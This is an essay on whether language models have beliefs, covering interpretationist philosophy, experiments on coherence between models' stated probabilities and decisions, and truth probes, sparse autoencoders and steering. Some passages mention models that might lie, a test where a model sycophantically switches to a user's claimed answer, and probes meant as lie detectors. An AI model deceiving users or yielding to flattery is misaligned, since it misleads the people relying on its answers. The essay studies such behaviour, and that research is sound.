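Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists have a reasonable case that language models have beliefs. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like, it may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation in terms of the model's weights would be far too complicated to use, whereas anyone can predict these answers by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. On this view, the model need not be conscious, and no particular part of it has to be the belief.

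### Why the system has to be roughly rational

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language. If the speaker says the same words whenever it rains, she can translate them as "It's raining" only if she assumes that he notices the rain and says what he thinks. Philosophers call this assumption charity. She must take him to be mostly right and mostly consistent, or she can't work out what he means or believes. In 1974, in a passage quoted in *The Normativity of Intentionality*, Davidson wrote of "the irreducibly normative element in all attributions of attitude".

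Daniel Dennett's version is a strategy for prediction that he called the intentional stance. To predict a chess computer's next move without examining its circuits, I assume that it wants to win and knows the position, work out what it ought to do, and expect it to do that. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts well enough has beliefs.

In 1974, David Lewis asked how we could tell what a man called Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean if we knew every physical fact about him. Lewis answered that the right interpretation is the one that best meets several requirements. For example, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and they should be the ones he ought to have, given the life he has led.

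To see why Lewis needed both requirements, suppose a language model reads a patient's file and recommends a test for kidney disease. Here are two explanations:

- The model believes that the patient is probably ill, and it wants ill patients to be tested.
- The model believes that the patient is probably healthy, and it wants healthy patients to be tested.

Either pair gives the model a good reason to recommend the test. Watching it deal with more patients doesn't help us choose between them, because if it recommends no test for the next one, the first explanation implies that it thinks she is healthy, and the second that it thinks she is ill. We could ask the model what it thinks, but someone who preferred the second explanation could add that it wants to mislead us. Lewis argued in 1983 that any interpretation that fits a person's behaviour can be scrambled into a perverse one that fits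 equally well. To exclude the second explanation, we have to say that nobody who had read the file would think this patient healthy, or that wanting to test only healthy people makes no sense.

Wilder, a computer scientist who studies beliefs in language models, writes in a blog post that he does "not see any way around some specification of a normative standard", by which he means the beliefs a rational agent ought to form in the circumstances. His reason is that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour.

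According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, Davidson's principle of charity rules out interpretations that make a person mostly irrational, but several others may still fit everything the person does.

### Sixteen questions about each case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the economist Alex Smolin and Wilder tested whether ascribing beliefs to language models is useful. They gave nine models three kinds of problem. In the first, the models read profiles of patients from an American health survey and judged whether each had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment had produced the higher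 average result.

There were 500 cases of each kind, and Smolin and Wilder asked a model 16 questions about every case. Three were about how likely something was, such as the patient's having kidney disease. The model answered one with a number, one with a phrase such as "somewhat likely", and one by choosing a range of probabilities. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these simply asked whether, for example, the patient should be screened. The remaining 12 put four decision problems in three different ways each. Here is one of the four:

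- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10 per cent.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs 9 times as much as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet gains 9*p* points on average and loses 1 − *p*, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 10 per cent. A model that answered only to maximise its average score would therefore answer all three questions the same way.

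Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, or that the player is a werewolf. If *P* is the chance that the model says yes to a decision, their formula is

log [*P* / (1 − *P*)] = α + β log [*z* / (1 − *z*)], with β greater than 0.

They estimated α and β separately for each question. Under the formula, the odds of a recommendation equal the odds of *z* raised to the power β, times a constant. If the constant is 16 and β is 2, for instance, a model with a degree of belief of 10 per cent will recommend screening about 16 per cent of the time, rising to half the time at 20 per cent and about 94 per cent of the time at 50 per cent. The larger β is, the more the model behaves as if it had a sharp cut-off.

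Without the restrictions, a single number could predict any set of answers. The digits of *z* could list the 16 answers as ones and zeros, and a rule for reading them off would always be right. Smolin and Wilder exclude this by allowing only simple curves that never fall as *z* rises.

Smolin and Wilder also need β to be positive. A model might recommend screening whenever it has put the probability of disease at 10 per cent, and recommend against screening whenever it has put it at 90 per cent. Its behaviour would be perfectly predictable, and a negative β would describe it well. But Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability a model states is, on average, equal to *z*, so the formula can't fit this behaviour with a positive β. If we dropped both assumptions, we could replace *z* with 1 − *z*, change the sign of β, and get the same predictions. This would be the perverse explanation of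 the kidney test again, with both beliefs and desires reversed.

### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some of the cases and tested it on others. In the test cases, they estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the same from decisions to likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the concordance index, which measures how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, was between about 0.8 and 0.95. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers (the R-squared). Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly followed general capability. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

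Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, predicting answers to kinds of question that the formula had not been fitted to. They used the same α and β for all the framings and put the stated threshold into the formula. They fitted it on two framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three kinds of problem, and then predicted answers where both the framing and the kind of problem were new. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate, with nearly perfect ordering and an R-squared of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. So someone who had seen how a strong model applied thresholds to werewolves could predict fairly well which bets it would accept about kidneys. For weaker models, the predictions were much worse than when the formula had been fitted to the same kind of question.

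The weaker models' answers also depended on how the problem was framed. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that didn't mention betting. This could be incoherence or consistent risk aversion. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether it is irrational. They still think the weaker models have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities, because all the models' answers tend to rise and fall together.

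For the strongest models, a single stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. But a model may not have one fixed degree of belief about a case. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So perhaps we should sometimes ascribe beliefs to a model in a particular conversation rather than to the model in general.

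These results are impressive, but a much simpler machine could match them. A kidney-risk calculator that calculated a probability from a patient's age and medical history, and compared it with whatever threshold it was given, would answer all 16 questions about a patient coherently. An interpretationist could say that the calculator has a very modest kind of belief. Or she could use Lederman and Mahowald's point that a good explanation covers many different circumstances, as explaining behaviour by beliefs does for the language models but not for the calculator. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

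The experiment also doesn't show what the beliefs are about. We call *z* a belief about kidney disease because the questions were about kidney disease and we take the model's answers to mean what they would mean in English. But the model could give the same answers if *z* were its estimate of how likely a typical doctor is to diagnose kidney disease. The disjunction problem therefore remains, even for a perfectly coherent model.

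### Saying one thing and doing another

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, an earlier study that Wilder worked on, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for disagreements between what models say and what they do. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They did this for heart disease, diabetes, and crying and fever in children.

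Yamin and colleagues let a model place any value on each diagnosis, and this value could depend on whether the patient was really ill, but they did not let it depend on the patient's file. Otherwise they could have explained every diagnosis as a preference for giving that diagnosis to a patient with that file, without ascribing to the model any beliefs about the patient's health.

Two tests are still possible even with so much freedom. If a stated probability sums up the information the model has about a patient, the model's diagnosis should add no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model puts the probability at 30 per cent for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses the condition in twenty of them. If those twenty turn out to be ill more often than the others, the diagnoses reflected information that the 30 per cent figure left out. The other test is whether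 the model becomes more likely to diagnose illness as its stated probability rises.

All 16 combinations of model and medical problem failed the test of whether the stated probability captures all the model's information about who is ill, though often by a small margin. Adding the diagnosis to the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and 5 or 6 per cent for the other models. Nine combinations clearly passed the test of whether diagnoses follow the stated probabilities, and only one clearly failed.

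Yamin and colleagues point out that passing both tests would show only that a roughly rational agent with the model's stated beliefs could have acted in the same way, and that a sufficiently clever liar could pass too. Passing therefore wouldn't prove that a model believes what it says. They also found that models whose diagnoses fit their stated probabilities well weren't always good at keeping those probabilities consistent with one another, so a model can come close to one standard of rationality and be far from another.

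Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested a standard for changing one's mind. Bayes' theorem says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds of one hypothesis against another:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on one hypothesis ÷ its probability on the other).

In one example from Imran and colleagues, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". If a model assigns this remark four times as high a probability for a fan of Austen as for a fan of Shakespeare, reading it should quadruple the model's odds on Austen. Imran and colleagues compared the change that each model's own probabilities implied with the actual change, in 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and earlier conversation.

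The correlation between the two was positive for every model and generally higher for larger ones. It was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. But all the models changed their odds too little. On a logarithmic scale, even the Qwen model's odds moved only about half as far as they should have, so in the Austen example they would roughly double. Imran and colleagues didn't test larger models, or any that had been trained further after learning to predict text. We might also doubt that they were measuring beliefs, since the probability that a text will continue with "Jane Austen" is about a text.

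### Names nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald think that the names language models invent are a stronger reason to ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions to the models. They first defend the opposite view, that a language model is a "cultural technology", like a library or a photocopier, with no beliefs of its own. If a photocopier copies a page about Shakespeare, the name on the copy refers to Shakespeare because the name on the original does. Similarly, when a model writes a new sentence about Shakespeare, the words could get their meanings from its training text, and the whole sentence could be meaningful because the model has learned to combine words in ways people can understand.

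This doesn't work for names that aren't in the training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a name for them and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before. A model could also draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, which wouldn't have existed until it drew them.

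On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular thing. If GPT-4 had such an intention, there is nothing mysterious about "Marion Starlight". Lederman and Mahowald consider four other places the reference might come from, and reject them all:

- **People who rated the model's answers during training.** Models without this training also seem to produce meaningful text.
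- **The model's creators.** One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second one's words had meanings.
- **The user.** A program that generated random prompts might happen to produce the same request, and the model's answer would seem just as meaningful.
- **The reader.** If frogs evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before it rained, English speakers could learn about the weather from them. But the frogs wouldn't be using the English word.

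Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising of these, and don't claim to have shown that no such account could work. The objection about creators seems weakest to me. A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. Most chatbots are made to produce English, and perhaps a similar general intention is enough for them, even if a model made for another purpose needs a different explanation. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, whose subtitle mentions "design intention", also holds that a model's sentences can be meaningful and true or false, although its names aren't connected to the chains of communication that link our names to their bearers.

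Hattiangadi and Schoubye also tie meaning to intentions, but they conclude that the models' words mean nothing. To choose between the two conclusions, we must decide whether we are surer that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre or that GPT-4 lacks intentions. An interpretationist can look for further evidence, for example by asking the model how Starlight felt about the Cult of the Supreme Being, which Robespierre founded. If the model kept giving answers that were true of Robespierre, including ones that didn't follow from its original description, the hypothesis that it intended to write about him would explain much of its behaviour.

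### Does an ideal have to be a norm?

If interpretationism is right, we can't ascribe beliefs without using some ideal of rationality. But using an ideal need not involve an "ought". Physicists often begin by calculating how an object would move without friction. When a block on a table slows down sooner than predicted, they add friction to the model, and nobody thinks the block ought to have kept going. Similarly, an interpreter can work out what a perfectly rational agent would do, use this to predict what a language model will do, and adjust the prediction when it turns out wrong.

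*Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative* makes a distinction that supports this reply, between the categories a norm sorts things into and what gives the norm its force. A speed limit of 50 sorts cars into those going faster than 50 and those that aren't, but only the law makes going faster an offence. Someone could use the same categories just to study traffic. On this view, Davidson's theory uses the categories of rational and irrational without requiring anyone to be rational, so it isn't normative.

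Davidson might answer that physicists could give up the frictionless model, whereas an interpreter who gave up the standard of rationality would no longer be ascribing beliefs. That may well be true, but it doesn't introduce an obligation. Nothing counts as a spring unless it tends to return to its shape after being stretched, but a spring that stays stretched hasn't violated an obligation.

A better objection is that the perverse explanation of the kidney test predicts the model's behaviour just as well as the sensible one. Predictive success then can't be our reason for rejecting it, and perhaps we do so only because nobody ought to conclude from that file that the patient is healthy. But we could also reject it by comparing the model's answers with the patients' actual health. If the number that the sensible explanation treats as a belief in illness tends to be higher for patients who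 are ill, we can say that it tracks illness. If the perverse explanation were right, the model would be getting the facts systematically backwards, and we'd need to explain how training had produced such a model. This reply relies on a theory of content based on causes or history, and such theories have their own difficulties. An interpretationist who wanted to do without them would find it harder to avoid the "ought".

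The standard Wilder calls normative may be only an idealisation of the kind physicists use. His experiments need only a description of how a coherent agent would behave. A researcher who thought maximising one's average score was a foolish way to make decisions could run the same experiments and get the same numbers.

### Which models ought to be coherent?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, make the stronger claim that some language models really are subject to norms of rationality. They distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational, because she isn't as she ought to be. A toaster is arational, because these norms don't apply to it.

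Hofweber and colleagues think a model that has only learned to predict text is arational too, because its states are for predicting text, not for being true. The training text also contradicts itself, so a model that learned it well would be incoherent, and requiring coherence of it makes no sense. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. But if developers then train the model to be truthful, truth becomes part of what its states are for. Those states can then be beliefs, and because contradictory beliefs can't all be true, the model ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues think the same can happen if developers connect a model to the world through a camera, or train it on text chosen for being true.

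They extend this to degrees of belief, which they measure by how likely a model is to answer yes when asked whether something is true. Suppose someone asks a model whether goldfish forget everything within seconds. It gives a probability of 0.6 to answers that amount to "yes", 0.2 to those that amount to "no", and 0.2 to replies that avoid the question. Its degree of belief, excluding the evasive replies, is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. When the model is asked whether it is false that goldfish forget everything within seconds, its degree of belief might be 0.45. The two values should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

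Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by James Joyce (the philosopher) to explain why this is bad for a model that aims at truth. Here are the Brier scores (squared distances from the truth) for that pair and for a coherent one, each added up over the two statements:

| Degrees of belief | If goldfish do forget | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.865 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

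The coherent pair of degrees of belief is closer to the truth whatever goldfish are like. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are.

I find what Hofweber and colleagues say about text prediction less convincing. A model trained on contradictory text doesn't have to have contradictory beliefs. A historian can consistently believe that some authors say goldfish forget everything and that others say they don't. In the same way, a model that has learned how often texts give each answer can be coherent about the texts. If we then treat its probabilities as degrees of belief about goldfish, any incoherence we find may come from how we measure its beliefs. A text predictor might also become more coherent without any norm requiring it to. All the models that Imran and colleagues tested were trained only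 to predict text, and the larger ones generally came closer to Bayes' theorem.

Hofweber and colleagues don't think norms for changing one's mind apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model that doesn't perceive anything. But the patient profiles in Smolin and Wilder's experiment look like evidence, since they contained information about particular people that the models used to reach their judgements.

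Even where Hofweber and colleagues' argument works, it does not obviously show that a model ought to be coherent. Joyce's proof shows that incoherence is a bad way of getting close to the truth. If training gave a model's states the function of being true, then incoherent states perform that function worse than they could. But as Papineau pointed out, a function sets a standard without creating a duty. Hofweber and colleagues call truth a "standard of correctness" for belief, which seems right. To show that the model ought to be coherent, they would have to explain why a network should do what its training made it for.

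### Faulty or badly described?

Suppose a model's output puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 30 per cent. In another conversation, someone tells it to recommend screening for anyone whose chance is at least 5 per cent, but it recommends against screening the same patient. We could call the model irrational for failing to act on its belief. We could also say that it didn't really believe the 30 per cent figure, or that it came to a different conclusion the second time. Or perhaps it isn't coherent enough for talk of belief to be very useful.

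For an interpretationist, the choice depends on what the model does in other cases. If nearly all its answers fit together, we can reasonably say that it has beliefs and made a mistake with this patient, as we would with a person. If its answers conflict all the time, ascribing beliefs to it explains very little. Lederman and Mahowald say that interpretationists would deny that a model had any beliefs if it gave inconsistent answers to every question. So the models that depart furthest from the ideal would not count as irrational, just as the toaster does not.

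When we call the mistake irrational, we mean that it departs from a pattern the model otherwise follows, which can be true even if the model had no obligation to follow that pattern. The model did fail to do what it was told, but we can tell that from the instruction and the model's two answers, without deciding whether it believed anything about the patient.

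## What do probes and features show about what a network represents?

Interpretationists look only at what a network does, but its activations may carry information that its outputs don't reveal. If a model calls a red tomato green because a user has asked for wrong answers, a researcher may still be able to tell from its activations that the answer is wrong. Researchers have therefore searched language models for a "truth direction", along which activations for true sentences lie towards one end and activations for false sentences towards the other.

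### How to fit a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used a typical procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They started with 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Half were true, and each was labelled 1 for true or 0 for false. They ran every sentence through a language model and recorded one layer's activations at the final full stop. Language models process text from left to right, so only the activations at the end can carry information about the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, their main model, this gave 4,096 numbers per sentence.

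They then fitted a probe to 1,116 of the sentences. The probe computes

p = σ(w · h)

Here *h* is the list of activations, minus their average over the training sentences, and *w* contains a weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into *p*, a number between 0 and 1. With only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, and weights of 2 and −1, the total would be 2.5 and *p* about 0.92. The researchers fit the probe by adjusting the weights until *p* is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. The fitted weights give the truth direction, which the researchers test on the remaining 478 sentences.

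Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful one might do processing that the network hasn't done. Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the eye already carry information about which objects a person is looking at, though the brain needs to do much more processing to extract it. A probe that only adds up weighted numbers can't do much processing, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already in an accessible form.

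The procedure needs a standard of correctness, which the labels supply. In their experiment, Poulis and colleagues define truth as agreement with the label. Nobody disputes where Paris is, but other cases are less clear. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, mention that a widely used data set includes the sentence "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which is debatable. Whichever label it has, a probe that gives the other answer is scored as wrong.

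So the people who wrote the labels set the standard. They use it to classify sentences as true or false, not to prescribe what the network or anyone else should assert or believe. But the standard limits what a probe can show, because researchers can label only sentences whose truth value they think they know. If they label carefully, "true" and "accepted by the people who wrote the labels" apply to exactly the same sentences in the data, so a probe that fits one fits the other equally well.

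### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this limit with contrast-consistent search, a method that uses no labels in training. The method relies on the logical fact that a sentence and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

Take the sentence "Goldfish forget everything within seconds" and its negation. The probe gives the sentence a number p⁺ and the negation a number p⁻, which are supposed to be their probabilities of being true. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the sum of two penalties, averaged over many such pairs:

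- Consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- Confidence: the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻, squared

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

With only the first penalty, a probe could avoid any penalty by always outputting 0.5, and with only the second, by always outputting 0. Together they favour probes that put the two sentences firmly on opposite sides. But they don't determine which side represents true, as the last two rows show. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so they used labels to choose between the sides, and no probe could score below 50 per cent. They also describe a way to make this choice without labels, using conjunctions.

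A probe could also get a low penalty just by detecting which sentence of the pair contains the "no". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of the "yes" versions from the activations of each "yes" version, and did the same for the "no" versions.

Averaged over ten data sets, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and probes trained with labels were right 83.7 per cent of the time. In another test, the prompts began with questions followed by wrong answers. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy stayed above 80 per cent. The method seemed to detect what this model "knew" even when the model output something else. However, these prompts had little effect on most of the other models.

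Like Davidson's interpreter, contrast-consistent search assumes that beliefs are consistent, so it would miss the beliefs of a model that regularly believed both a sentence and its negation. Here too, the assumption needn't imply that the model ought to be consistent.

The probe's numbers aren't degrees of belief either. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that replacing 0.6 and 0.4 with 0.99 and 0.01 always lowers the penalty, however unsure the model is.

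### What the early probes found

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods on LLaMA 30b, a model with 60 layers. For the supervised method they used sentences that Azaria and Mitchell had collected about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts, plus a set about capitals. They trained each probe on all the subjects but one and tested it on the one they had left out. The probes did fairly well, from 73 per cent for animals to 97 per cent for capitals in layer 56. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the results for the same layer:

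| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 82% | 77% |
| Negated sentences | 37% | 46% |
| Negated sentences, after further training | 57% | 63% |

The further training included the original versions of the test sentences and the negated sentences about the other subject. Even then, the probes did only a little better than guessing.

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have been right about 18 per cent of the time on the negated facts, since it would have been wrong wherever it had been right about the unnegated version. The actual figure was 37 per cent, so negation affected what the probes measured but did not consistently reverse it, as it reverses a statement's truth value.

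Contrast-consistent search did no better. Its probes achieved very low penalties, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. A probe in layer 56 gave the plain sentences an average of 0.99 and the negated ones 0.01. It had learned to detect negation, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had adjusted the activations as Burns and colleagues recommended. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces such failures to an unstated assumption that, once the difference between "yes" and "no" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference is between true and false.

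Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better engineering wouldn't be enough, because many other properties satisfy the same constraints as truth. This is the disjunction problem arising in practice. The goldfish sentence is false, so a probe for truth might give it 0.05 and its negation 0.95. But people often say that goldfish forget everything within seconds, so a probe for "widely said to be true" might give 0.95 and 0.05. The two probes have the same penalty. The supervised method has the same problem if the labels agree with popular opinion. If the labels include some popular mistakes, "widely said to be true" will fit them better than truth does.

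Consistency can sometimes separate truth from common opinion, though. Hardly anyone has an opinion on whether a certain small town has more than four bakeries, so neither that sentence nor its negation is widely said to be true. A probe for common opinion should give both a low number, and if both get 0.05, the consistency penalty is 0.81. On a data set full of obscure sentences, the penalty would therefore favour a probe for truth over one for common opinion. But models learn from what people write, and may carry no information about whether such sentences are true.

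### What later probes can and can't do

Negation is now much less of a problem. Poulis and colleagues trained probes only on plain sentences about cities and tested them on negated ones. They measured how often a probe gave a true sentence a higher number than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. In layers 4 to 10 of their main model, the score was close to 0, meaning the probes ranked nearly every pair backwards. In the middle layers, the probes worked well. The early layers seem to combine truth with whether a sentence contains "not", and later layers seem to separate the two. This can't fully explain the earlier failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers.

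Including negated sentences in the training data also helps. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how models respond to descriptions of their users, fitted one direction to plain and negated sentences about cities and Spanish vocabulary. It reports that this direction scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on new sentences when applied without changes in 15 models.

Researchers have also checked whether probes rely on wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared earlier probes with classifiers that saw the words of each sentence but not the activations. Probes trained on sentences about which of two numbers is larger or smaller were 97 per cent accurate on Spanish translations, while the word-only classifiers were 49 per cent accurate. But probes trained only on "larger than" were 7 per cent accurate on "smaller than" in one model and 55 per cent in another. In the first model, the probe had apparently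 learned which number was larger, not whether the sentence was true.

Harder sentences remain a problem for probes. One of Poulis and colleagues' examples is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on similar sentences with two cities scored only 0.57 on sentences with five, although one trained on five scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three. A direction that tracked what people usually write would fail on such sentences, because few people have written that (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. But a direction that tracked truth would also fail if the model hadn't worked out the answer by the end of the sentence. Comparing the probes with the models' own answers might have helped to decide between these explanations, but Poulis and colleagues didn't do this.

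*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple sentences also worked on logical combinations of them and on short question-answering tasks, but it concludes that such probes probably capture an overlap between truth and what people widely accept. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes often don't transfer between tasks, and concludes from this that models have several unrelated "geometries of truth".

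Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, think both can be right, because a model may have some directions that work for one subject and others that work for many. They tested definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. The fictional truths include that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, and the ethical items include "I told the jury the correct information", which counts as positive because it describes good behaviour. The probes generalise impressively, but these examples make "truth" a less convincing name for the direction. Frodo is fictional, so a direction that groups the sentence about him with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" may track something more like what a well-informed reader would accept.

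Probes trained on these five kinds of sentence failed, with scores of around 0.55, on two further data sets whose labels follow different standards. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked a model science questions, then asked them again after a user who claimed expertise had given an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. They judged the model's second answer against its first, which they took to show what the model believed, rather than against the facts. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted *true* statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. On this second set, a probe would score 0 if it tracked literal truth perfectly and 1 if it tracked the user's expectations, and the probes' scores were close to neither.

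A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the data sets together did well on all of them. So some direction fits all these labels, which depend on the facts in some cases, the model's first answer in others, and a user's expectations in others. It is hard to say what single property this direction would represent, except the one that the researchers' labels happen to share.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect such a direction. It analyses a simple model that reads one statement and then completes another. If the first statement is true, the second is more likely to be true as well, and a truth direction lets the model adjust its prediction accordingly. Training to predict text might therefore produce such a direction. But the prediction depends on whether the first statement resembles those that usually come before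 correct ones, and in real text that may depend as much on common opinion as on truth.

### Directions first, names later

To build a probe, researchers choose a property, such as truth, and look for a direction that matches it. They can also start with the activations, without choosing properties in advance. A common method is to train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce each set of the first network's activations by adding up only a few directions from a large stock. A researcher or another language model then reads the passages for which a direction is most active and names the direction, for example "Texas" if the passages all mention Texas.

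With this method, as with "horse", the standard of correctness comes from the name given to the direction. If a direction is active for passages about Texas and also for one about Oklahoma, its activity on the Oklahoma passage is an error if it represents Texas, but not if it represents the southern plains. The autoencoder's training doesn't determine which it represents, because it measures only how well the directions rebuild the activations. Choosing the name that gives the fewest errors brings back the disjunction problem.

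The Anthropic study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds used a related method and tested its labels by steering. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered Austin, and features they had linked to Texas were active. When they suppressed these features and activated ones they had linked to California, the model answered Sacramento, as they could have predicted from the labels. If the features linked to Texas had merely responded to the word "Dallas" and played no role in the answer, suppressing them would have changed nothing.

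### From reading to using

Levinstein and Herrmann explain the need for such tests with a story about an uncle who gives advice on shares and is always wrong. His nephew can forecast prices accurately by reversing his advice, but the uncle doesn't believe these forecasts or use them when he buys shares. A probe may likewise extract accurate information from activations that the network uses differently, or not at all.

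*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but a probe could classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The network might still not represent the board, because its activations must carry some record of the moves, and the probe might have learned during its own training to compute the position from that record.

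To test this, a researcher can edit the activations. In Goldstein and Levinstein's simplified example, one number is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. She changes the number from 1 to −1 and leaves the list of moves unchanged. If the network's next move is one that would be legal with a white piece on the square, she has good evidence that the network uses this number to keep track of the square. If only the probe were computing the board state, the edit could not have this effect on the network's moves.

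Steering can also show that a network doesn't rely on the direction that's easiest to read. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's. Steering along directions specific to one kind of data raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general truth direction lowered it by 0.07. A ratio of 4 would rise to about 4.2 in the first case and fall to about 3.7 in the second.

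These effects are small and mostly occur where the model already favoured the correct answer. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones that a probe can read but the model doesn't use as a unit. They also note that the test covered factual knowledge, while the general direction partly reflects sycophancy. In either case, a high score on many data sets doesn't show that a direction helps produce true answers.

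Even successful steering shows only that the network uses a state, not what the state is about. The answers counted as correct in this experiment are also the ones reliable sources give, so strengthening a state that tracked what those sources say would make these answers more probable too.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns these points into a general test. Like Millière and Buckner, Harding asks whether a pattern of activations carries information about a property, whether the network uses that information to perform its task, and whether the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

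The first condition holds if a researcher can train a successful probe. To test the second, she changes the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same results. If the network then does its task worse in the expected way, it was using the information. Suppose a model has to continue "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the change removes information about whether the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally probable. If the model switched to "was", the researcher would have removed something else.

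The same activations carry information about many other properties, and in practice a researcher can't check them all. Harding recommends controlling for as many as possible and comparing the intervention's effect with that of random changes of the same size.

The third test concerns the network's failures. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. She changes the activations so that the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving everything else as it was. If the model now makes "grammatical" more probable, its original activations had misrepresented the word.

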